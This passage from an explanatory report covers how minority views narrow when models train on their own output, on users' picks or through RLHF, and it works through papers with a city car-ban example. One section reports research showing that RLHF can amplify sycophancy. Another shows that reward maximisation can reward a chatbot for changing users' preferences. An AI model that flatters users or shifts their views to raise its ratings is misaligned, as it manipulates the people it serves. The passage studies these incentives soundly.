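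These formulas assume unlimited data, which rules out chance losses, and perfect copying, which rules out sharpening. They therefore leave out both mechanisms of collapse and predict that the model never changes at s = 1. If the model's output is sharper than its training data, each round adds a new distortion that fresh text has to counteract. The following table applies a temperature of 0.8 to the 60/40 split and, separately, to a 1% view. In the second row, each round adds as much text as the original pool contained.

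| Training data in each round | 60/40 split after ten rounds | 1% view after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's text only | 98/2 | practically 0% |
| All earlier text plus the latest model's | 66/34 | 0.19% |
| 90% latest model's text, 10% fresh human text | 85/15 | 0.12% |
| 50% latest model's text, 50% fresh human text | 63/37 | 0.58% |

Keeping everything looks good after ten rounds, but without fresh text it only slows the drift, and the split reaches about 75/25 after a hundred. The proof of bounded error doesn't apply here because it concerns random errors, while sharpening always shifts the split in the same direction. Fresh text stops the drift. The split eventually settles at 92/8 with 10% fresh text and stays at 63/37 with 50%. The rare view survives in both cases, keeping a little over a tenth of its original share with 10% fresh text and a little over half with 50%.

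### Sampling in the learned proportions

Sharpening would not occur if the model's output kept the proportions of its training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) call a training method consistently calibrated if the models it produces keep those proportions to within an error δ. Their example is a set of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the original labels are "nurse". A program that always chooses the likelier label will label every woman a nurse, and those labels then enter the next dataset. A program that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the proportions the same.

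Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under calibration, the total distortion never exceeds δ/(1 − s), however many rounds follow, where s is the model's share of the new data. The limit is 2δ when half of the new data come from the model and 5δ when 80% do, so it is useful only if δ is small. In one of their image-labelling tests, about 70% of the people in certain kinds of scene were labelled female, but the first model labelled 90% female. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% female when 80% of the new data were model-labelled and 95% when half were, so the additional human labels made little difference.

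They also compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when 80% of each round's new data came from the model. They counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens covering 90% of the probability, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. This is good evidence that the way a model generates text affects how stable the loop is, but the number of quotation marks is a poor measure of opinions.

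### When the fresh text already carries the model's influence

These guarantees all assume that people stay the same. Hardt's human distribution never changes, and Taori and Hashimoto always draw their new human examples from the original distribution. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, nobody reads the generated stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as real data.

A resident who has discussed the car ban with a chatbot for a year may write her next forum post unaided and still use the chatbot's arguments. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) classes text from people's interactions with models as "(semi)-synthetic", and predicts that such text will dominate the available corpus and that the line between human and synthetic data will blur. Her post would probably still count as human under that scheme, since she wrote it without the chatbot.

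Suppose first that people keep their own views and only their text leans towards the model. Half of each round's data is the model's output, and the other half is text by people in which the model has a weight of b = 0.2. The effective synthetic share is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. At b = 0.8 it is 0.9, so a corpus half written by people behaves like one with only 10% fresh text. At a temperature of 0.8, the 60/40 split then moves towards 92/8, compared with 63/37 if people's text didn't lean towards the model. If the model copies its data faithfully, it still returns to people's own distribution, but more slowly.

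In the second city, people adopt the views they last expressed, so the human opinions that the model converges toward also change. Suppose 5% of residents want a full ban and the first model never proposes one. Again, half of the data is the model's output, b is 0.2, and there is no sharpening. Support for the full ban falls to 4%, then 3.6%, then 3.4%, while the model gradually proposes it more often as it learns from what residents write. Both rates settle at 3.3%. A third of the support is permanently lost, but a developer who compared the model with the latest human text would find no difference between them.

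When sharpening is added, fresh text no longer stops the drift. At a temperature of 0.8, the residents' own split moves from 60/40 to 71/29 after ten rounds and continues towards 100/0, although people write half of every round's data. Fresh data preserve variety only to the extent that people write things they did not get from the model. None of the collapse experiments described here includes people responding to the model, so they can't show how large this effect is.

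### Slant without collapse

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested whether preventing collapse also keeps a model politically balanced. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then for ten generations on its own continuations of those articles. They used a separate classifier to measure the political slant of the text.

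After the model was trained on the balanced articles, 53.7% of its output leaned right. By the sixth generation, 67.6% did. Centre-leaning articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones had almost vanished, and the range of views had narrowed as well as shifted. But the text was also becoming repetitive and close to gibberish, which makes a classifier's labels hard to interpret. When the researchers kept 10% of the real articles in each round, the text stayed readable and the right-leaning share ended lower, at about 42%.

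The evidence for slant without collapse comes from another run, which began with only centre-leaning articles. Keeping 10% of them prevented collapse, but the centre-leaning share of the output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent bias from growing. But all the reference data in that run were centre-leaning, so the model may simply have been learning them more thoroughly. Either way, old data can preserve only the range of views they contain.

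Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that tracked changes in slant and 1,033 had weights that tracked changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups, which the researchers take as a sign of distinct mechanisms. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the result suggests that slant and collapse are unrelated, but it doesn't identify a mechanism for either. The researchers generated all the text without random sampling, which is an extreme form of sharpening and probably overstates what would happen with a product that samples its answers.

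Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found a similar order of events with gender stereotypes. They trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies it had partly written. Their main bias index measures how unequally the model recognises men's and women's professions. When each generated biography began with a human-written opening, the index rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The index reached 19.4 by the fifth round. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the index peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5.

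### Several models and one pool of text

In the cases discussed so far, each model trains on its own output. But the web contains text from many chatbots, and developers also use one another's models to generate training data. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse networks of models that each have their own source of human data.

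In the simplest case, every model takes a share s of its data from the same equal mixture of all the models' output, so only the human data make the models differ. The differences between them shrink to 1 − s of their original size, and the variance to (1 − s)². At s = 0.5 a quarter of the variance between models remains, and at s = 0.8 only 4% does. Sparser connections between models preserve more of the variance, and in a network with a tenth of the connectivity, by Wei and colleagues' measure, up to 83% could remain at s = 0.5.

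They tested the theory on four image generators with different source pictures. One had only cats and deer, for example, and another only horses, ships and trucks. Overall, the generators became more alike when they used more synthetic data and when the network was denser. A generator that trained only on its own output was an exception, since its images drifted away from the others' as their quality fell.

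Wei and colleagues compare the average output of each model, which doesn't show how much each model's own output varies. An image generator trained only on cats and deer produces more varied images after training on another generator's ships. Similarly, a chatbot trained mostly on cyclists' forums could learn the shopkeeper's case from another chatbot's output. A resident who uses only that chatbot would then see a wider range of views, while one who consults several chatbots to hear different opinions would find them increasingly similar.

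## What happens to minority views when users' ratings choose the next round's data?

In the collapse experiments, each model trains on whatever the last one produced, but real users choose which outputs to publish. A resident who gets two drafts of a letter about the car ban posts the one she prefers and deletes the other, so a web crawler can find only the one she posted. This selection, called curation, can change the mix of views even if every model copies its training data perfectly.

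The models in this section keep users' preferences fixed, which isolates the effect of selection. Any narrowing of the text therefore can't come from users changing their minds.

### Users as a filter

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) bases its set-up on Midjourney, an image generator that shows four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it.

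In their model, a user sees K outputs drawn independently from the current model. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the user picks it with probability

e^r(x) / (the sum of e^r over all K outputs).

With K = 2, this is the formula that reward models use for comparisons. The next model then learns the distribution of picks exactly.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by its highest possible value. The average therefore keeps rising as long as users like some outputs better than others. In the end, the expected reward reaches its maximum and its variance falls to zero.

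Several outputs can remain even when the variance in reward is zero, because all the outputs tied for the highest reward survive in their original proportions. If residents liked two proposals exactly equally, both would remain forever. Exact ties between political views are presumably rare, but near-ties may be common, and the slightly less popular view would then take a long time to disappear.

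The researchers tried this on a generator of small pictures in ten classes. Each round, it produced 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred aeroplanes, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the user preferred pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. The classes' shares of the pictures still became increasingly unequal, apparently because some classes are easier to identify than others.

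The second run is the better analogy for opinions. A resident who picks the better-written letter isn't expressing a view on the car ban, but if the chatbot happens to write more smoothly about compromises than about full bans, these choices will still favor compromises.

### A 60/40 preference, round by round

Suppose the chatbot proposes either rush-hour restrictions (A) or a full ban (B). Residents see two drafts at a time, and when the drafts differ, 60% of picks go to A. Let p be A's share of the model's output. Both drafts propose A with probability p², and then the resident can only pick A. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p). So

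next p = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

Starting from 50%, A's share rises to 55%, 60% and then 65% in the first three rounds. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, although residents still prefer A by only 60 to 40. After ten rounds, 79% of pairs consist of two drafts for A, so most residents who would rather post B see no draft for it.

The change is largest when the model is evenly divided, because users then most often get to choose between the two views. Once A dominates, B loses about a fifth of its remaining share per round. A view that starts at 5% and loses comparisons 60 to 40 falls to 0.6% after ten rounds.

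Rarity alone does not put a view at a disadvantage here. A view that starts at 5% and that users prefer in 60% of its comparisons grows to 25% in ten rounds, so the text becomes more varied for a while before its variety falls.

The margin also matters a lot. If A wins only 51% of comparisons, it makes up 55% of the output after ten rounds and takes about a hundred rounds to reach 88%. At GPT-4o's pace of major updates, a hundred rounds would take about twenty years.

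Fresh human text stops the takeover. If half of each round's data is new text split 60/40, then

next p = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × [p + 0.2p(1 − p)],

which settles at √7 − 2, or about 65%. With only 10% fresh text, it settles at 84%. In Ferbach and colleagues' picture experiment, mixing in two-thirds real pictures kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose a little before levelling off.

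Fresh text also makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the ratings. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that without reference data the process converges, but a small change in the ratings can change where it ends. In the example, A's share eventually reaches 100% if A wins 51% of comparisons and falls to 0% if it wins 49%. When half the data is fresh text split 60/40 in A's favor, A's share settles at 60.5% in the first case and 59.5% in the second.

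Zhao and colleagues guarantee a single stable end state for finite K, the number of drafts users choose among, if the synthetic share of the data, s, is below 1/K. That means less than half the data when users choose between two drafts, and less than a quarter when they choose among four. Ferbach and colleagues' limit on how far the model can drift from the reference data requires the same condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it looks very cautious when preferences are mild. The example with 10% fresh text violates it by a wide margin and still settles.

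### The same arithmetic in RLHF

Developers of chatbots mostly don't train on users' picks directly. They use RLHF, usually with a penalty that keeps the new model close to a reference model. The training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. β is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with feedback strength, b.

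This problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). A 60/40 preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), so

odds of A against B = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 1 and a reference model split 50/50, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and A gets 60%. The result of the next round depends on which model the developer uses as the reference.

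If the developer resets the reference to the latest model, A's odds grow by another factor of 1.5. After T rounds they have grown by a factor of 1.5^(T/β), the same as after one round with the penalty divided by T. Ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, and A ends up with 98%.

If the developer keeps the original reference, each round solves the same problem and A stays at 60%. This assumes that the reward model doesn't change. It shouldn't if preferences are fixed, because how often A beats B in a comparison doesn't depend on how often the chatbot proposes A.

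Curation behaves like the version with resets, because each new model trains on picks from the latest model's output. Ferbach and colleagues show that when K is very large, t rounds of curation give the same result as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. Smaller K slows the process. The table gives A's share when the first model is split 50/50.

| How the developer trains the next version | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
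|---|---|---|---|---|
| On picks from two drafts | 55% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| On picks from four drafts | 58% | 82% | 96% | over 99% |
| On picks from two drafts, plus half fresh text at 60/40 | 58% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| RLHF, β = 1, reference reset each round | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| RLHF, β = 1, reference fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1, reference fixed | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

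As the last row shows, a fixed reference stops narrowing from compounding across rounds, but if the penalty is weak, all of the narrowing can happen in the first round.

The reference may also not stay fixed over several generations of a product. A developer's next chatbot usually starts from a newly pretrained model, and the web text used to train that model may include letters that the last chatbot drafted. This would partly reset the reference without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose half the text behind each new reference is human text split 50/50 and the other half is the last chatbot's output. With β = 1, A then settles at 69% instead of 60%.

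*Success Can Still Fail* (2026) distinguishes mixing reference examples into the training data from adding a KL penalty. If half the data is human text in which the minority view, B, has 40%, B can't fall below 20% of what the model learns, however one-sided the picks are. A KL penalty guarantees no such minimum, and at β = 0.1 B is left with 1.7%.

### Preference collapse

Even one round of RLHF with a perfect reward model can misrepresent what people want. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the reference model. The solution to the RLHF objective includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor, so its biases carry over into the trained model.

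With β = 1 and a 50/50 reference, the trained model matches the raters' 60/40 preference for A. If the reference already favours A by 90 to 10, the trained model produces A 93% of the time. If the reference favours B by 99 to 1, the trained model produces A only 1.5% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which some people's preferences almost disappear from the model's output. They focus on minorities, but under the same formula a lopsided reference can also suppress a majority's preference.

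Researchers checked whether two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, gave some answers much higher probabilities than others when used as reference models. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared the probabilities the reference model assigned to them. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is length, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A two-page letter supporting a full ban is far less probable than a two-line letter supporting the same ban. How common a view is depends on the total probability of all the texts that express it, which can't be determined by comparing two individual texts.

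*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a penalty preserves some of the base model's variety, which otherwise keeps declining. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the trained model gives every answer some probability if the reference model does.

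None of this contradicts Xiao and colleagues' formula. They show that without the KL penalty, a 51% preference turns into 100% of the output. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the penalty with. It protects variety compared with training without a penalty, but it distorts people's preferences compared with a model that reproduces them in the right proportions. The proof that no answer's probability reaches zero is correct but not very reassuring, because the probability could still be as low as one in a million.

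Much therefore depends on how varied the reference model is. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model on tasks with several correct solutions and tested a penalty for moving away from the initial model. On the PantryPlan task, where the initial model scored 0.91 for diversity, the strongest penalty kept the score at 0.93, while a method that replays solutions found earlier scored 0.56. The model trained with the penalty also solved slightly more problems. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty again gave more diversity than replay, but the model found a correct solution within eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for replay.

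These tasks have checkable answers, so the trade-off may be different for opinions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. A penalty that kept a chatbot close to such a model would mainly preserve that model's narrow range of opinions.

### Raters who disagree with one another

A 60/40 preference among 100 residents could mean that each resident picks A six times out of ten, or that 60 always pick A and the other 40 always pick B. When users choose between two drafts, the formula is the same in both cases, so the view of 40 committed supporters of a full ban disappears from the model's output as quickly as it would if no resident had a strong preference.

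Whether disagreement protects minority views depends on the kind of disagreement a model assumes. Zhao and colleagues treat differences between raters as random variation around one shared reward. Under this assumption, curation still converges on the outputs with the highest average appeal, because no group consistently prefers anything else.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), two groups of raters have different reward functions, and each selection uses one of the two, drawn at random with fixed odds. When K is large and the groups' favourite answers are far enough apart, the model settles on a mixture in which each favourite's share is close to its group's share of the raters. Answers that neither group rates near the top disappear. In the city, two camps would form. When the two favourites are close together, the model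 converges on a compromise.

Whether a minority view B survives depends heavily on K, the number of drafts each rater chooses from. Suppose every rater picks a draft for their own side whenever they see one. When drafts for B are rare, the fraction of raters who see one is about K times B's share of the output, and only B's supporters pick it. Under Falahati and colleagues' update rule, B can then survive only if its supporters make up more than 1/K of the raters. With two drafts, that means more than half, so no minority survives. With four drafts, a 40% minority keeps 32% of the output, and with eight it keeps 39%. A 10% minority would need more than ten drafts per choice. Developers usually collect comparisons between two answers, so this result is unfavourable for small groups.

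Falahati and colleagues' picture experiment shows a similarly sharp drop. With two equal groups of simulated raters, the output had the same entropy as three equally common classes. With a 40/60 split, the entropy was equivalent to 2.2 classes, and with a 30/70 split it was equivalent to 1.04, hardly more diverse than with one group.

All these models assume that everyone draws from the same pool of answers, but a chatbot can adapt to the person asking. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse prompts that reveal the user's stance. They prove that RLHF makes any trait more common exactly when the reference model's answers with that trait have a higher average (exponentiated) reward than those without it. As in the 60/40 example, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that have the trait, so it is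 close to zero when nearly all or nearly none of them do.

If raters reward agreement, the chatbot will recommend a full ban more often to cyclists and less often to drivers. Each resident then reads a narrower range of views, but the city's overall spread of opinion may not shrink, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A researcher who looked only at what the model tells one type of user could easily mistake this for narrowing across the population.

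### Saboteurs, developers and rival models

Some raters may try to push the model away from what other users want. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company paying people to make bad picks on a rival's platform. They find that the outcome depends on the covariance between the saboteurs' rewards and genuine users' rewards. If the two rise and fall together, the expected reward still rises. If they move in opposite directions, the model may stop improving or get worse, and adding real data is not enough to prevent this.

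In the two-answer case, a small group of raters who always pick B can reverse the outcome. If one rater in six always picks B and the rest prefer A by 60 to 40, the votes split evenly and neither answer has an advantage. If one in four always picks B, B eventually takes over. If half of each round's data were fresh text that favored A by 60 to 40, A would instead settle at 58%, compared with 65% if no raters always picked B.

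The mathematics is the same for a paid saboteur and for a resident who sincerely wants a full ban and always votes for it. A developer who filters out raters for consistently disagreeing with the majority would remove both.

Developers make selections too. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the developer first filters the model's outputs and the public then picks from what remains. Variety disappears fastest when the two have identical preferences. When their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. For example, if the developer rates rush-hour restrictions and more buses highest, while the public rates rush-hour restrictions and a full ban highest, the model ends up proposing only the restrictions.

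When the developer's and the public's favourites don't overlap, the developer determines what survives and the public can only choose within that set, according to the paper. This result depends on the set-up. If both selections reweight the same answers every round and the pools are large, the order of the selections makes no difference, and the answer with the highest total reward wins. In the paper's test with GPT-2, where the developer wanted shorter answers than the public did, answer length first moved to the developer's range and then drifted upwards.

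The paper also proves that whenever the two sides' favourites differ, no curation scheme of this type can simultaneously keep the answers that only one side prefers, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same end state from any starting point.

The effect of users' picks is harder to predict when models train on each other's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each learn from real data, raw synthetic data and users' picks, with some of the data coming from the other model. Both models stabilize if every round includes enough real data, but more curation no longer guarantees that a model suits its own users better. The picks of one model's users change the data that the other model trains on, and the other model's output then enters the first model's training data, where it may shift the first model in the opposite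 direction. Zhang and colleagues measure how well each model suits its users, not how varied its output is, so their result doesn't show whether a second model would protect minority views or help remove them.

### What collapses in iterative RLHF

In iterative RLHF, the developer retrains the reward model on new comparisons of the latest model's answers, then trains the language model again. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses "collapse" to mean that the model's answers stop matching what people value, which is different from a narrowing of opinions.

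When a reward model overrates a type of answer, training makes such answers more common. They then fill the data for the next reward model, and that data can reinforce the original error instead of correcting it.

A change to the language model affects its expected reward directly, by changing which answers it gives, and indirectly, because the new answers change the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues derive the indirect effect, which standard training methods leave out. A method that accounted for both effects would avoid answers whose scores are likely to fall once the reward model has been trained on them.

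A correction was tested on Llama-3.2-1B, with another copy of the model simulating the human raters. After 500 rounds, a separate model judged the answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It preferred the corrected version's answers 440 times and the standard version's 256 times, with 121 ties. That correction used the simulated raters' true preferences, which a real developer doesn't have. A version that didn't use them won by only 242 to 201. In smaller simulations, the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model often helped.

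None of these experiments measures the range of views. The reward model's blind spot could be that it overrates letters that sound balanced, which would narrow the opinions in the output. It could just as well be that it overrates a confident tone, which suits an extreme letter as much as a moderate one. In the 60/40 example, B disappears even though the reward model predicts people's preferences exactly.

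Gauthier and colleagues use a fixed reference model in their theoretical analysis, but they note that practical iterative methods can apply the penalty against the previous round's model instead. Their correction is the same either way, but for minority views, the choice of reference model determines whether the narrowing compounds.

### Which real systems work like this

Midjourney and JourneyDB match the curation model most closely, because users pick one of four outputs and only the picks enter the dataset. But they involve images, and JourneyDB is one dataset among many. The nearest equivalent for text is a resident who posts the better of two drafts of her letter where a crawler finds it. The letter then joins a huge amount of text that nobody selected this way, so versions of the model with fresh data are more realistic than those without.

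Best-of-N fine-tuning also resembles curation, but a reward model picks the answers. Gauthier and colleagues used it in their Llama experiment, generating eight answers each time and training on the highest-scoring one. This can be much harsher on minority views than selection by people. If people prefer A to B 60/40, a reward model that has learned this correctly scores A slightly higher every time, so B wins only if all eight answers propose B. A model that started out proposing A and B equally often and fully learned those picks would propose A 99.6% of the time after one round.

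Gauthier and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini as examples of iterative RLHF, in which developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons. It is harder to establish which reference model today's chatbots use, because the summaries that developers publish under European law describe training data but not the penalty for departing from the reference model.

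User ratings fit the curation model less well. Someone who presses "Love" on one of Meta's chatbot replies, or thumbs-up in ChatGPT, has usually seen a single answer rather than chosen between a letter for A and a letter for B. Training also combines these ratings with other rewards, so a mild preference for one side of the car-ban debate may have very little weight.

All these calculations assume that people's tastes stay fixed while the text around them changes, which is probably their least realistic assumption. If preferences drift towards the model's answers, as in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), any answer can end up as the only one, including one that most people disliked at the start.

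## What changes when the users' own preferences move towards the model?

If people's tastes are fixed, ratings pull the model towards what people already like. But a resident may favour a full car ban partly because of what she has read from the model. Retraining on her ratings then feeds some of the model's earlier influence back into it, and neither she nor the developer can easily tell how much.

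Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them. Suppose a chatbot argues better for rush-hour restrictions than for a full ban. Residents who want restrictions rate its replies 0.9 on average, and residents who want a ban rate them 0.7. When it talks someone out of the ban, that conversation is rated only 0.3. Over ten conversations with one resident, the chatbot's ratings total 7.0 if it helps her argue for the ban, and 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4 if it changes her mind in the first. A method that maximised total ratings would therefore favour changing her mind, whether or not she would have agreed to that beforehand.

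Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. They replace its single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences and the system's actions can change θ. The same reply can then score well by the preferences the person had before the conversation and badly by those they have afterwards, so someone has to decide which scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural ways to decide. Each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

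This argument is about incentives and doesn't estimate how much real chatbots change people's preferences. In the three models below, preferences change as a by-product of use, without anyone trying to change them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* extends the curation model to preferences that change over time. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study people and a model that learn from each other's beliefs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person a separate assistant.

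| | Drifting tastes | Shared beliefs | Personal assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes in people | One average preference for the whole population | Each person's estimate of an unknown quantity | Each person's values |
| Who uses which model | Everyone uses the same one | Everyone uses the same one | Each person has her own |
| What the model learns from | Users' picks | Users' stated beliefs | Its own user's past values |
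| What enters from outside the loop | Reference data, if the developer adds any | Each person's new evidence | A changing world that people adapt to |
| Do people influence one another directly? | No | No | Yes |
| What can get stuck | Any single output | A wrong answer | Outdated values |

### Curation by users whose tastes drift

The drifting-tastes model keeps the picking rule from the curation papers. Each output has features, such as its topic or tone, and a preference is a set of weights on those features. An output's reward measures how well its features match the preference. The picking rule now multiplies this reward by τ, the sharpness of users' choices. After each round of retraining,

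new preference = (1 − b) × old preference + b × average features of the new model's output.

This formula has no permanent term for users' original preferences. Like the residents of the second city, users therefore have no view independent of the feedback loop to return to.

If the developer trains only on users' picks, the model can end up producing any one output and nothing else. Suppose the chatbot proposes only rush-hour restrictions. Residents can then pick only restrictions, and the next model learns only from those picks, so retraining doesn't change what the chatbot proposes. Meanwhile, residents' preferences drift further towards restrictions. The same can happen with a full ban or any other proposal, however few people liked it at the start. In this state, called lock-in, one opinion dominates and the alternatives can no longer recover within the loop.

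A calculation shows how the less popular view can win. Suppose the first chatbot proposes restrictions (A) in 80% of its drafts, but residents prefer a full ban (B) by 60 to 40 when they see one draft of each. Residents choose between two drafts. A and B share no features, τ is 1 and b is 0.2.

| Round | A's share, fixed tastes | A's share, drifting tastes | How often residents pick A over B, drifting tastes |
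|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 61% | 76% | 55% |
| 10 | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 20 | 6% | over 99% | 72% |

With fixed tastes, the residents' preference for the ban gradually prevails. With drifting tastes, restrictions lose ground for three rounds, but by then residents have read so much about them that they slightly prefer them, and restrictions start to gain. Even at round twenty, residents would pick the ban in more than a quarter of mixed pairs, but they hardly ever see a mixed pair.

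Every output can be an end state, though not necessarily a likely one. The paper proves that an output takes over if it starts close enough to dominance. For views with no shared features, the proof requires that the output make up more than seven-eighths of what the model produces and that people's preferences already be close to it. The example above starts well outside those limits and still locks in, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

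Outputs with identical features can survive together, as exact ties can when users' tastes are fixed. A chatbot could still argue for restrictions in a hundred different wordings after it had stopped arguing for a ban, and a measure of variety in wording would not detect the loss.

### How much reference data is enough?

Reference data, from people the model has not influenced, can make the outcome independent of the starting point. Suppose half of each round's training data is human text that always favours the ban by 60 to 40. In the two-draft example, A then settles at 37% from any starting point. With only 10% human text, two outcomes are possible. If the first model is evenly split, A ends at 81% when residents initially prefer A by 60 to 40, and at 10% when they initially prefer B by the same margin. The human text is the same in both cases, but there is too little of it to override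 the residents' initial preference.

The paper's theorem gives a sufficient condition for a single end state. In terms of the synthetic share, s, it is

s × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

L_p limits how much a difference between two models can grow through one round of picking, and L_w does the same for a difference between two preferences. The theorem's condition does not include feedback strength, b, so the guarantee is the same for slow and fast drift. Sharpness greatly affects the largest synthetic share that the theorem permits. The table shows this share, along with how users would choose between an output that matches their preference perfectly and one that doesn't match it at all.

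| Sharpness τ | Choice between perfect match and no match | Largest synthetic share with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 to 48 | 12% |
| 0.41 | 60 to 40 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 99.3 to 0.7 | about one item in ten billion |

The experiments, run with τ = 5, started with an image generator that produced ten classes of picture in roughly equal numbers. In each round it made 10,000 pictures, a simulated user selected 5,000, and the generator trained on those. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share of the pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. In a run where the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, evenly divided among the classes, the class shares stayed close to equal in both runs.

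That last result is encouraging for the use of reference data, but it doesn't test the theorem, because a synthetic share of 10% is about a billion times the limit the theorem guarantees. The theorem's condition is evidently much stricter than necessary. Even when users pick at random (τ = 0), it allows a synthetic share of only one-sixth, although any share below 100% would then lead to a single end state.

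The runs without reference data are also a weak test of drifting preferences. The researchers set b to 0.01, so at least 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. The users who liked aeroplanes and cats each got what they liked, which would also have happened if their tastes had been fixed.

Faster drift slowed the takeover by aeroplanes. With b = 0.3, the user's preference moved towards the generator's early, varied output, which weakened the preference for aeroplanes and made the picks less one-sided. Aeroplanes still became more common, and as they did, the user's preference for them recovered. Users who adapt to the model can therefore delay narrowing if its output is varied, or speed it up if its output is already lopsided, as in the car-ban example.

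Real training was also slower than the paper's formula predicts. With choices this sharp, made from a very large pool, the share of aeroplanes should rise from 10% to 94% in a single round. The generator needed about 20 rounds, presumably because brief training reproduces the selected pictures only partly. A second type of image generator reached only 58–59% aeroplanes after ten rounds, in three runs with different random seeds.

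The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and news articles in four categories. A simulated preference for sport raised sports stories to more than 90% of the output within ten rounds, and a preference for science and technology had the same effect for that category. However, GPT-2 learned imperfectly, and its output was uneven even when it trained entirely on real articles divided evenly among the categories. The experiment also measured categories of news rather than opinions. A chatbot could cover sport, business and politics in the right proportions while presenting only one side of each dispute.

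All these results describe one preference for the whole population. If the average resident moves from favouring the ban to favouring restrictions, the model can't show whether everyone moved a little or a minority moved a lot. Giving each group its own preference would address this. The paper defines such a model but leaves its behaviour as an open question.

### Beliefs that people and the model count twice

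Some disagreement rightly disappears as evidence accumulates. For example, a car ban changes shops' sales by some definite amount, and residents who keep checking the figures should come to agree on it. Qiu and colleagues ask when a shared model would lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

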